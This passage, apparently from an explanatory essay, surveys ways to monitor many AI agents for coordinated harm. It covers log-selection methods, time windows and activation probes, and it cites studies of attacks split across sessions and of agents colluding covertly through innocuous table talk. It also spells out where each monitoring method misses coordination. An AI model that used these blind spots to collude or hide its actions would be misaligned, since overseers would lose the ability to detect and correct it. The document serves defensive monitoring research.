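The simplest way to look for links between agents would be to read every pair of logs together. For 1,200 agents, that gives

1,200 × 1,199 / 2 = 719,400

pairs. Each log appears in 1,199 of them, so this takes 1,199 times as much reading as going through every log once. If each log had a million tokens, the total would be about 1.44 trillion. At 400 million tokens a minute, the highest speed that OpenAI allowed the investigators, this would take about 60 hours. In practice the logs are often longer and have to be read in pieces. With five pieces per log, each pair of agents makes 25 pairs of pieces, or about 18 million in all. Even this would miss a harm that needs three agents, and there are about 287 million groups of three.

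Giving a monitor the full log in one text works poorly, even when it fits. *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (2026) tested how well language models detected 26 attacks, each split across separate sessions. A judge that read each session separately caught 14, and one that read the full log caught 13. The first caught six that the second missed, apparently because the suspicious parts were lost among everything else in the full log, and the second caught five that the first missed. A third judge, which read only a selected part of the log, caught 19. All three missed the same five attacks. The sample is small and the sessions weren't necessarily concurrent, but the results suggest that selecting the right parts of the log matters more than including everything.

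There are several ways to make the selection:

| Events read together | Does event order affect the selection? | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Events that use the same file or channel | No | Channels that the log doesn't record |
| Events whose data may have reached a risky action | Yes, through the order of dependent events such as a2 and b1 | Links with a missing edge |
| Events with similar text | Not if the comparison uses finished logs, but grouping events as they arrive can depend on arrival order | Parts that serve one purpose but look different |
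| Events in the same time window | Only through the window each event falls in, not through the order inside it | Steps that lie far apart in time |

Selecting agents by shared files takes little compute because a program can do it without a language model. The program reads each log once, lists the agents that used each file, and passes on the lists that include a risky combination, such as an agent with customer data and an agent that can send email. In the six-event run, it selects A and B and leaves out C, whichever of the 90 interleavings the merged file contains. The method stops being useful when all the agents use the same channel. In the Hugging Face incident, all 1,200 agents used the message board, so it would have left all 719,400 pairs to check.

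A more precise method is to follow the data backwards from a risky action, for example from B's email to A's write. In the Hugging Face case, matched writes and reads could narrow the selection in the same way. But if the order of a2 and b1 is undetermined, this method leaves A out of the selection, so the program should also follow links marked "order unknown", and so should graph detectors.

Similarity is the only method in the table that can connect agents without a recorded channel or a common time. It suits divided tasks in which the parts mention the same target or repeat the same wording. It is a poor choice for the accidental leak, because the file, not the wording, connects a2 to b1.

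Time windows help a monitor spot bursts of activity. *Principled Detection of Coordinated Manipulation from Aggregate Distortion and Account Reuse* (2026) uses them to look for groups of online accounts that act together. It first scores each interval by how far total activity differs from normal, without using the accounts' identities or the order of their actions. It then checks which accounts keep appearing in the unusual intervals. An unusual interval alone doesn't prove coordination, since many people may react to the same news, and an account that appears often may simply be busy. The method was made for online accounts, but the two-step check would also apply to AI agents.

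The length of the window is a compromise between keeping related events together and limiting how many agents are included. On the Hugging Face message board, one agent created a mailbox, and another left a message in it about five hours later. A one-hour window would have separated these events, while a day-long window would have included nearly every agent. Overlapping windows solve the smaller problem of a boundary falling between two related events.

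A monitoring system should combine these methods. When the log records the channel, shared files and data flow can identify candidate agents, and similarity can add agents that have no recorded link. The monitor can then read the selected events in one of the layouts described earlier. It should also read a few random groups of agents to check for coordination that the selection missed.

### Looking inside the models

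If agents hide their coordination in ordinary-looking messages, even a well-chosen set of logs may not reveal it. A developer with access to the models' internals can also use a probe, a small classifier trained on a model's activations (the numbers it computes as it reads and writes). In *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, Rose, Cullen and colleagues (2026) ran a probe on each agent, combined the scores for the group, and tested this approach on NARCBench, their benchmark for secret cooperation between agents. In one task, agents play blackjack, and two of them pass on information about the cards through harmless-sounding table talk. The best method for each of four models reached an AUC of 0.99 to 1.00, while language models that read only the transcripts, without examples of such signals, could not tell the games with collusion from those without it.

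That result may be weak evidence that a probe can detect a decision to cooperate. Mohsin and Rahman (2026) point out in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* that the cooperating agents had all been instructed to cooperate and the honest ones hadn't. When Mohsin and Rahman added agents that received the same instruction and refused, the NARCBench probe could not distinguish them from the agents that complied (AUC 0.46). Mohsin and Rahman's own probe, trained on agents that were free to choose, did better, but it caught only 45% of attempts at a false-alarm rate of 1%. Rose and colleagues also found that their probes transferred only partly to settings where agents began to cooperate without being instructed to.

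The order of a merged log doesn't affect such a probe, because it uses the activations from when each agent wrote its own messages. But the group result still combines separate scores, so the argument about the three notes files applies here too. The method can work when secret cooperation changes each agent's activations. In the accidental leak, neither A nor B is hiding anything, so their activations would probably look the same whether or not the customer data left the company.
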